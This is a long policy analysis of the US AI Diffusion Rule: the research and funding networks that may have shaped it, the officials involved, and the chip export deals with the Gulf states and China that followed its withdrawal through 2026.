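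They acknowledged weaknesses in the theory. Algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, and a small specialised model might be dangerous without reaching a threshold. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle, and governments could misuse them to spy on people or concentrate power.

People can accept the theory of compute governance without fearing a catastrophe. In 2019, Saif Khan used the concentration of the supply chain to argue for equipment controls. The paper cited the October 2022 rule as an example of compute governance already under way. It appeared 16 months after that rule, so it can only have influenced later ones.

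### What the researchers recommended for exports

Sastry and colleagues described a dozen ways to use compute, from a register of AI chips to a system that would let several parties veto a risky training run. They wrote that they were not prescribing specific policies and that they "vary significantly in their views" of which, if any, would be desirable.

They were lukewarm about export controls. They thought denying chips to particular countries could discourage harmful uses, but would also raise international tensions, encourage rivals to make their own chips, block beneficial uses and concentrate power in places that had compute. They wanted more research into narrower alternatives.

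Their discussion of where chips should go focused mainly on getting more to poorer countries. They suggested training people to build and run data centres, sharing facilities among several states, and reserving some existing capacity at subsidised prices. The AI Diffusion Rule's national caps went in nearly the opposite direction, although many poor countries would have bought far fewer chips than their caps allowed. Two footnotes offer more support for the rule. In one, the authors wrote that policymakers might reasonably prefer to keep compute in countries with capable governments, to prevent misuse or diversion. In the other, they noted that international agreement on responsible use might be harder to reach if many countries had large amounts of compute.

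The paper also discusses slowing AI down. A government could limit how many AI chips companies make each year, which might give safety research time to catch up but would also raise prices, discourage investment in factories and anger chipmakers. BIS gave a similar reason for the AI Diffusion Rule, citing the need to allow time for safety mitigations, but the rule limited where chips went, not how many were made. Gregory Allen of CSIS said in January 2025 that Nvidia had more than one willing customer for every chip TSMC could produce, and that the policy was meant to shift Nvidia's sales, not reduce them (CSIS). A chip that couldn't go to Malaysia would probably have gone to Texas. That would have done little to slow the development of dangerous AI, since the leading developers were American.

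Researchers had more influence on rules about renting chips. In 2023 Heim, Janet Egan and others proposed closing the rental gap in the 2022 controls with "know-your-customer" rules, which would require cloud companies to check who was renting large amounts of compute. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included a version for foreign customers training very large models. Here a proposal from compute governance research came before the government acted, but any China hawk would have shared its purpose.

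### RAND, CNAS and the Institute for Progress

Three think tanks published work before January 2025 on problems the rule addressed. In an October 2023 paper on chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a register of advanced chips and inspect a random sample to check that buyers still had them. In May 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published a study of how thieves might steal model weights, with five levels of protection that developers could adopt. The Institute for Progress, which promotes scientific and industrial innovation, began a series that year on making it easier to build large, secure AI data centres in the United States.

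All three received money from Open Philanthropy. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It received another $10.5 million that October. Its chief executive, the former CSET director Jason Matheny, divided that money among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies and a research fund (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). RAND received a further $2.5 million in 2024 (Open Philanthropy). These gifts total $28.5 million, given largely for Matheny to spend as he saw fit.

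RAND told Politico that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its conclusions. CNAS said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources. Some of the think tanks' work supports their claims of independence. Open Philanthropy funded research by CNAS's Paul Scharre with a grant in 2020, yet Sastry and colleagues cite him among the critics who thought Washington had imposed the 2022 controls too early and should have kept China dependent on democratic suppliers. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, which its technology and security centre helped fund with philanthropic gifts, rejects the idea that the race is a short sprint won by whoever first builds artificial general intelligence. That conclusion weakens the case for keeping other countries a year behind.

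The think tanks' best-known work on the AI Diffusion Rule came after its release. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) explained how the rule used compute as leverage to shape the spread of AI. RAND published the paper on 14 January, a day after the White House announced the rule. Heim had probably started work before the announcement, but that doesn't show that he helped draft the rule. Oracle had attacked a leaked version in December, so people outside government knew roughly what was coming. On 17 January, Heim and Egan, who was by then at CNAS, discussed the rule on a podcast (CNAS's *Lawfare Daily* (2025)).

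CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule that April, after it was finished, so the endorsement does not show that CNAS helped write it. The earlier proposals by Heim, Egan and Fist are better evidence of influence, because officials could have read them while drafting the rule.

### The Horizon fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology specialists who work temporarily in government, Congress and think tanks. Open Philanthropy effectively created it in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first group of fellows. In October 2023 Politico reported that current and former fellows were working at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on two congressional committees, and for senators writing AI legislation. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023)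 reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in recent months, most with links to effective altruism. This growth came too late to explain the October 2022 rule, but early enough that it could have influenced the AI Diffusion Rule.

Critics told Politico that the arrangement gave donors a hidden influence over policy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and those companies might benefit from the laws that fellows helped draft. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme pursued no particular policies and did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing or placing them. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said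 it would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said in the document that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

The critics in Politico's reporting worried about domestic matters, above all a proposal to license developers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* identified a fellow much closer to chip policy, a data scientist at BIS who researched "export controls and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks". Another fellow supported export control work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both received offers to stay in government.

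The BIS fellow's subject matches one of the stated reasons for the AI Diffusion Rule, that powerful models might help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction. This is the most direct known link between a safety-funded programme and the agency that issued the rule. It is weaker evidence of influence because the dates of his fellowship and his part in the drafting are unknown. Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies had given BIS the same warning, so even if he advised the drafters, he would have been one of many raising it.

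Horizon told the Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host offices directed the fellows' work. It had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also hosted fellows. Senator Jim Banks, who later introduced the GAIN AI Act, was one of the Republican hosts. His office did not say whether its fellow had helped with that bill.

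### RAND and Biden's AI order

RAND staff helped prepare Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised a Politico investigation into their role. In a letter to Matheny the following September, Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, said Politico had reported that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, on powerful models. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate panel six weeks before Biden signed it.

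RAND disputed how much its help had mattered. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements could both be true even if his staff helped substantially. Cruz's own conclusions need more caution, since he presented the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, and in his letter he asked for records about AI and online speech, not export controls.

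Section 4 of the executive order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS used the same number in January 2025 as the threshold for controlling model weights. If RAND staff helped write section 4, their work may have influenced the AI Diffusion Rule through this number, but the available accounts don't show who chose it. An official who needed a threshold for the most advanced models in 2024 had an obvious reason to reuse one that was already in a presidential order. BIS also used the number for a different purpose, to require export licences, which are a much heavier burden than reporting.

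The executive order also made companies report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. For 16-bit operations, that comes to:

10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H100s

The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. This is probably a coincidence rather than another borrowed threshold. BIS said it based the operators' limits on the clusters that leading developers would need, and Allen noted that Elon Musk's xAI had recently built a world-leading data centre with 100,000 H100s.

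Matheny gave stronger evidence of RAND's influence on chip policy. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a White House action due the following week. Biden signed the AI order on 30 October, so the controls were almost certainly the rules BIS had released on 17 October. Matheny had reason to overstate RAND's influence to his own staff, and "informed" can mean anything from writing a clause to supplying a statistic. Still, the October 2023 rules extended chip licensing to the Gulf, and the AI Diffusion Rule grew out of that extension.

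### What went wrong in the Gulf

Once BIS required licences for chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, officials had to decide whether to approve the applications. Approving them might have given Chinese institutions access to Gulf data centres, while refusing them might have pushed the Gulf states towards China.

Officials learned from the negotiations over Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 how they might meet both concerns, and how slow the process could be. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials failed to reach a wider agreement with the Emirati government, and that Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated waiting for licences. Repeating the negotiations for dozens of countries would have overwhelmed the small staff who handled them.

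The main provisions for the middle group of countries addressed these difficulties. Officials had used Microsoft as a gatekeeper in Abu Dhabi, and the rule would have let approved American cloud companies do the same elsewhere. Its "national" status offered other local companies terms like those G42 had accepted. The rule also offered to double a country's cap if its government gave assurances, a standard version of the wider agreement that officials had failed to get. Allen said the rule applied the logic of the G42 deal "to the entire world". Emirati diplomats had told him they were willing to separate from China in AI because American technology was so much better, which encouraged the idea that other countries would accept the same bargain.

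Other departments had to agree to the rule. The Carnegie Endowment described a long and sometimes contentious process that left it full of compromises, and the law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), also attributed it to several agencies. Neither named the drafters or said what each department wanted. In WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, recalled an earlier disagreement in which the White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did.

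The Carnegie Endowment reported that the rule's final requirements for model weights were lighter than leaked drafts had suggested. These requirements depended more on fear of what powerful AI might do than any other part of the rule did, so officials who held that fear did not get everything they had asked for. Companies may have influenced the change, since they had seen enough of the proposal to complain that they had only ten days to comment.

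Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a public interview on 9 December 2024, while officials were finishing the rule (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Allen asked him why data centres had to be in the United States rather than, for example, Canada. Buchanan answered that the country had regretted letting chip manufacturing move overseas. He listed the administration's aims as building AI at home, making it safe, attracting talent, using it in the competition with China and stopping China from building it alone. He also said that "you can go faster when you go safer", comparing AI to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. Someone who wanted to slow AI development would probably not have chosen that comparison, though an official speaking for the White House would also have avoided sounding hostile to progress.

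On 13 January the White House repeated the point about offshoring and said it wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails". Jensen Huang wants much the same thing, but he thought the rule would have the opposite effect.

The rule had allies outside the AI-safety movement. On 2 January the House Select Committee on the CCP "strongly encourage[d]" the administration to go ahead, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, then defended the rule's approach in the Wall Street Journal. They argued that the first nations to build powerful AI would gain a strategic advantage.

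### The provisions compared with earlier proposals

The table compares the rule with what researchers had proposed and what the government had already done. "Matched" means an earlier research proposal had the same basic design, "partly matched" means one shared an important feature, and "unmatched" means the research described here contained no such proposal.

| Provision of the AI Diffusion Rule | Earlier research | Earlier government action | Match with the research |
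|---|---|---|---|
| Licences required worldwide | Sastry and colleagues warned of the costs of broad denial | Licensing for the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023 | Unmatched |
| National caps on chips | They discussed a limit on total production, not national caps | None | Unmatched |
| No licence for small orders | They wanted to leave small-scale computing alone | Exceptions for consumer chips | Matched |
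| More chips in return for a government's assurances | None | Attempted agreement with the Emirates | Unmatched |
| Vetted companies as gatekeepers | Customer checks by cloud companies | Microsoft–G42 deal | Partly matched |
| Limits on renting out enough compute to train frontier models | Customer checks proposed by Egan, Heim and others | Reporting under Biden's AI order | Partly matched |
| Operators count their chips for BIS | Registers of chips | Conditions in individual licences | Partly matched |
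| Most compute stays in the United States and allied countries | Preference for countries with capable governments; Institute for Progress on building at home | Subsidies for American chip factories | Partly matched |
| Controls and security conditions for model weights | RAND study of protection against theft | The 10^26 threshold in Biden's AI order | Partly matched |

The earlier research matches the rule most closely on supervising who rents the chips, where the chips are and whether model weights are secure. It matches least on the worldwide licences and national caps, which caused most of the anger at the rule. None of the earlier proposals compared here recommended those provisions, though officials may have had private advice on them.

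The rule also left out many of the more ambitious ideas in compute governance. It did not require devices that would let officials disable a chip remotely, automatic monitoring of what each data centre was training, or approval from several parties before a company could begin a risky training run. It put no limit on training in the United States, where American companies were doing most of the frontier work. A drafter whose main worry was an AI escaping human control would have wanted some way to stop dangerous training there.

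The researchers may have influenced the rule more by supporting its general premise than by shaping any single clause. Carnegie's analysts wrote that the rule rested on the assumption that greater scale in computing, data and use would produce major breakthroughs within the next decade. Sastry and colleagues had given evidence for the part about computing, without which the national caps made little sense. But AI companies held the same belief and were spending billions of dollars on that basis, much of it on Nvidia's chips.

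### Where the officials went afterwards

David Sacks's March 2026 post about Biden staff joining Anthropic responded to a revived 2024 video in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Biden officials' supposed push to centralise AI "absolutely horrifying" (MRC Free Speech America).

Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly's moves to Anthropic show that the company valued their knowledge and that they were willing to work there. The moves don't show what Chhabra believed in 2024, let alone in 2022. Officials of a defeated administration need new jobs, and a company that wants strict controls on China has reason to hire someone who helped write them. A job offer made before January 2025 would be more troubling. Federal ethics law generally requires officials to stay out of decisions that directly affect a company they are negotiating a job with, so Chhabra's and Kelly's recusal notices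 would show when any talks began.

Matheny's link to Anthropic began after he left government. In September 2023 he became one of five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. RAND told Politico that he had no financial interest in the role and that it had reviewed possible conflicts. Anthropic later said he had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was a trustee when he told RAND staff about the organization's influence on export controls, but he had left the trust before officials did most of the work on the AI Diffusion Rule.

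Buchanan's route into government is more informative than anyone's later career. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used official records to show that Matheny brought him from CSET to the White House under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not secretly paying a White House official. But the records do show one CSET veteran recruiting another, which supports the claim about staff.

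Critics could add that CSET's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic's first large fundraising round in 2021, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. The Examiner cautioned that the two men's ties to CSET did not mean its donors dictated their opinions. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner also confused two policies. It credited Buchanan with the controls on chips for China, then said Trump had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". Trump's officials had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, but the main controls on China remained.

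### Records that could settle the question

Successive drafts of the AI Diffusion Rule would show when the caps, the country groups and the control on model weights appeared, and which office added them. Comments from the departments of State, Defense and Energy would show who supported each provision and why. The claim about motive would be much stronger if, for example, the weights control first appeared in a memo about AI escaping human control, and weaker if the caps came from officials trying to finish the Emirati negotiations.

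Calendars and visitor logs could show whether the rule's drafters met people from RAND, CNAS or Anthropic, but researchers would have to compare those meetings with the drafters' meetings with Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft. Emails and attachments would be more useful, since a meeting alone doesn't show that the drafters took any advice. The BIS fellow's assignments and the analyses Matheny mentioned in October 2023 would also help.

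Much of this material will be hard to get. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't request papers from Biden's White House until January 2030, and Biden can keep some confidential advice closed until 2037. The Commerce Department can refuse requests for records of its internal deliberations or choose to release them. Since January 2025, those records have been controlled by the Trump administration, whose officials blame "doomers" for the rule.

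## Chip sales to the Gulf and China after the withdrawal

What Trump's officials did after dropping the AI Diffusion Rule gives a good idea of which parts of the old policy they objected to. They approved more chips for the Gulf than the rule would have allowed at the time. They stopped sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025, agreed to allow them again that July, and in December approved sales of another with almost seven times its processing performance.

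### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

Trump was in Riyadh on 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. The same day, Nvidia said it would supply Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Humain planned to buy several hundred thousand over five years. By the CSIS paper's figures, a GB300 has a TPP of about 59,800, so the first order was roughly 1.08 billion TPP, more than the rule's basic three-year cap of 790 million for Saudi Arabia.

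Two days later Trump and the Emirati president unveiled a plan for a 10-square-mile data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts of power, starting with 1 gigawatt. According to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would build it and American companies would run the data centres. The two governments would tighten checks on customers and reserve the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the deal allowed the Emirates 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

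Lennart Heim of RAND estimated that the finished campus could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other AI project announced by then, according to The National (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a vetted American operator keep no more than 7% of its compute in a country like the Emirates. To fill the campus under that limit, American operators together would have needed this much computing power worldwide:

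2,500,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 35.7 million B200s

The campus could therefore have begun under Biden's rule but would not have reached full size for many years.

These were political agreements and did not authorise any exports. Sellers still needed licences for the Gulf under the October 2023 rules, which the Trump administration kept enforcing, and the licences came slowly. Microsoft said it received one in September 2025 for chips equivalent to about 60,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, to use in its own Emirati data centres. The administration did not approve sales to G42 and Humain until November.

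### Licences and deliveries in the Gulf

On 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the Commerce Department approved sales to both companies. Each could buy chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, as Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. In TPP, each approval comes to:

35,000 × 59,800 ≈ 2.09 billion

That equals about 132,000 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited an approved "national" operator to 1.58 billion TPP at the end of 2025 and 5.06 billion in 2027. If G42 had qualified, it could eventually have bought more under Biden's rule than under this approval. The two administrations differed more over whether to have a fixed ceiling than over the first shipments.

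The AI Diffusion Rule listed each of its security conditions for operators, including a requirement for windowless server rooms. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions only "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies. Hawkins's sources would not describe them, so outsiders can't check whether they are as strict as Biden's.

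BIS went much further for the Emirates in July 2026, moving the country into group A:5, which gets the best treatment in the export control system. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that press reports exaggerated the change, because BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced chips and exempted only approved buyers. These are the Emirati government (including its armed forces), G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. The rule doesn't limit how many chips they can buy.

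The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires the two firms to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. BIS doesn't explain what becoming a U.S. company would involve. It says approved buyers remain subject to its controls on particular uses and users, which include the November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. G42's suppliers would therefore need a licence if they knew it planned to exceed that limit.

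G42 has also accepted closer supervision than Biden's rule required. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot system that uses cryptography to track every workload on G42's clusters and lets American partners check in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called this voluntary system "incredibly positive". Such monitoring is a compute-governance idea that BIS had left out of the AI Diffusion Rule. But Helberg wanted it for an ordinary purpose, to keep out people who would break American export rules.

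Far fewer chips have been delivered than announced. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived, without saying how many. A year earlier, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), he had said the campus would have 200 megawatts in 2026, which is 4% of the planned total. Less is known about deliveries to Humain. It announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia-based capacity in October 2026, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)).

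War has since changed the plans for the campus. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. A month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming the Abu Dhabi site as a target. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the Emirates now plan a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. Biden's rule barely addressed the risk of such attacks, and its critics paid little attention to it. Officials had worried mainly about who might use or steal chips in the Gulf.

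### The April 2025 stop on the H20

The Biden administration had let Nvidia sell the H20 in China, but the Trump administration stopped the sales less than three months after taking office. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China and the other embargoed countries, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a stock-market filing. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, or a combination of the two. This closed a gap left by TPP, which ignores memory.

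BIS acted without publishing a rule, using its power to inform a company directly that a product needs a licence, as it had with the A100 and H100 in August 2022. This method lets BIS impose a licence requirement quickly and lift it just as quickly.

Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and orders it had already placed with suppliers, less than the $5.5 billion it had expected. It had little hope of selling the H20 elsewhere because buyers outside China could get Nvidia's top chip of the same generation. The analyst Richard Windsor, quoted by Mobile World Live, put the H20's processing speed at about 14% of that chip's.

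The only reason officials gave Nvidia was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. That is the oldest worry in American chip policy towards China, dating from the Obama administration's listings of 2015. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China committee had asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, for reasons that didn't depend on a theory about runaway AI.

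Some people with ties to the safety movement did want the ban. The Institute for Progress, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, argued that Tencent had already put H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rules, and that DeepSeek had probably broken the same rules (Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). But a hawk would find this argument just as persuasive, because it was about Chinese companies breaking an existing American rule.

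The April ban is hard to reconcile with the claim that chip controls come from doomers. Sacks was in charge of AI policy and the administration was about to drop the AI Diffusion Rule when it restricted a chip that Biden had allowed. Sacks could reply that holdovers or outside advocates pushed the ban through before he and others stopped it, and the quick reversal is consistent with that. But no official has blamed the ban on doomers, and officials soon gave a different account of it.

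### The reversal and the 15% share

In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip". If he was describing the original plan, officials had restricted the H20 partly so that they could later lift the restriction in exchange for something else. He may instead have been presenting a concession as a strategy, since China had cut off the magnets during a tariff war.

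In August Trump said that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the sales to China. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors that officials expected to receive 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The 15% share earned very little. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the share comes to about $7.5 million.

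Republicans who favoured strict controls objected to the government taking any payment for the sales. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, warned that the arrangement gave it an incentive to approve sales that would help Chinese AI. A payment to the US Treasury would not reduce any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands. Trump called the chip obsolete, and officials could argue that they had judged it harmless enough to sell regardless of the payment, but that would make it hard to explain why it had needed a licence in April.

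### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, a few days after meeting Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its processors are the same, so it has the same TPP. The table compares it with the H20 and with the ceiling BIS set in January 2026 for case-by-case review.

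| Chip | TPP | Compared with the 4,800 licence threshold | Compared with the new 21,000 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 49% | 11% |
| H200 | 15,832 | 330% | 75% |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 436% | just under 100% |
| GB300 | about 59,800 | 1,247% | 285% |

BIS kept the 4,800 threshold, so an H200 for China still needs a licence. But officials now review applications case by case for chips with up to four times that performance, provided the chips also meet a limit on memory speed. BIS evidently set the performance ceiling to include the AMD chip, which falls below it by less than 1%.

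At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H20s would need about 195 days to train a model with 10^26 operations, Biden's threshold for controlling model weights. The same number of H200s would need 29 days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to chip sales to China. The seller must show that the sale won't cause shortages for American buyers, and shipments of a given chip to China can't exceed half the volume sold in the United States. These two conditions have a similar purpose to the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had just helped to defeat. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security). Military users remain excluded.

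*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US licensed some Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each. That many chips provide 1.58 billion TPP, twice what the AI Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed all of India or Poland over three years. The comparison makes the old rule look slightly stricter than it was, since vetted companies could have exceeded the cap in those countries. But even if Biden's officials were too strict with friendly countries, Trump's became remarkably lenient with some Chinese companies.

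### Charging for an export licence

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this strictly, ruling in 1998 that the government could not collect a harbour tax on exports, because the tax was based on the value of the cargo rather than the cost of the exporter's use of the harbour. A 15% share of revenue looks even less like a fee for a service. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

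Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay a share of their revenue, which defenders can call a bargain rather than a tax. That defence holds only if the companies could have refused and still received their licences. A court may never decide the question, because Nvidia and AMD were the obvious plaintiffs and had the most to lose by annoying the administration. In August 2025 the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

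Officials found a more careful method for the H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but the January rule eases the review only for exports from the United States, and Covington (2026) notes that officials still presume denial for shipments from anywhere else. Each H200 must therefore enter the United States before going to China, and there the laboratory tests it and the importer pays a 25% tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that Trump imposed the tariff at the same time as the rule, on chips in the same performance range.

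A tariff on imports is not a tax on exports, and Congress has given the president power to impose tariffs for national security reasons. A challenger could answer that the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, so in practice it falls largely on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. That argument is respectable, but harder to win than a case against the 15% share would have been.

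### Beijing's response

China's government was a bigger obstacle to these sales than the US government. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied that it had one, but officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, particularly for government work.

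Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. Members of Congress were proposing to require location tracking in exported chips, and Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The suspicion may also have been convenient, because Beijing wanted customers for its own chipmakers.

The H200 met the same resistance, although it was a much better product. On the day BIS released the January rule, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the chip. By July more Chinese companies had American licences to buy it, but deliveries were negligible, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

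In August 2026 Beijing began approving imports case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that those chips were meant to go to Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. Nvidia still told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

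Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter, Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on 17 November. If the 25% tariff applied to the full price, the government would have collected about $600 million. But Kress also said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and that its forecast included none, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Huang had put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, so even the best quarter for these sales brought in less than a fifth of his estimate.

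Nvidia's reasons for stopping are less clear. Huang had resigned five days before, the company's ties to China were under investigation, and the new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries. It cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks China would rather build demand for its own chips. Both governments had made the business unreliable enough that Nvidia could reasonably give it up, at least for a while.

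| Deal | Legal form | Announced terms | Known result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain | Export approval, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Deliveries unclear; more capacity announced in October 2026 |
| G42 | Export approval, then licence-free status from July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, later no set limit | First Nvidia chips in the Emirates by May 2026, number unknown |
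| Abu Dhabi campus | Agreement between governments | 5 gigawatts | First phase under construction; plan under revision after Iranian attacks |
| H20 for China | Individual licences and an unwritten 15% share | No published limit | Few sales |
| H200 for China | BIS rule and a 25% import tariff | Up to 100,000 for some companies | $2.4 billion in one quarter, then none forecast |

### Lobbying, donations and family business

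Critics argue more simply that the sales happened because the sellers and buyers paid for access to Trump. Some of the facts they rely on are well documented. NPR reported on 9 April 2025 that the White House had shelved its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club where seats cost $1 million. But officials told Nvidia the same day that it would need a licence, so any benefit from the dinner was short-lived. Nvidia later appeared on the White House's list of donors to Trump's new ballroom, and Huang said he was proud to contribute.

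In May 2025, two weeks before the campus announcement, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, announced that the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX would use its digital currency for a $2 billion deal. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs G42. The New York Times examined the MGX and campus deals that September and reported no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House has said that Trump's children manage his assets and that he has no conflict of interest, and World Liberty has denied any connection with chips.

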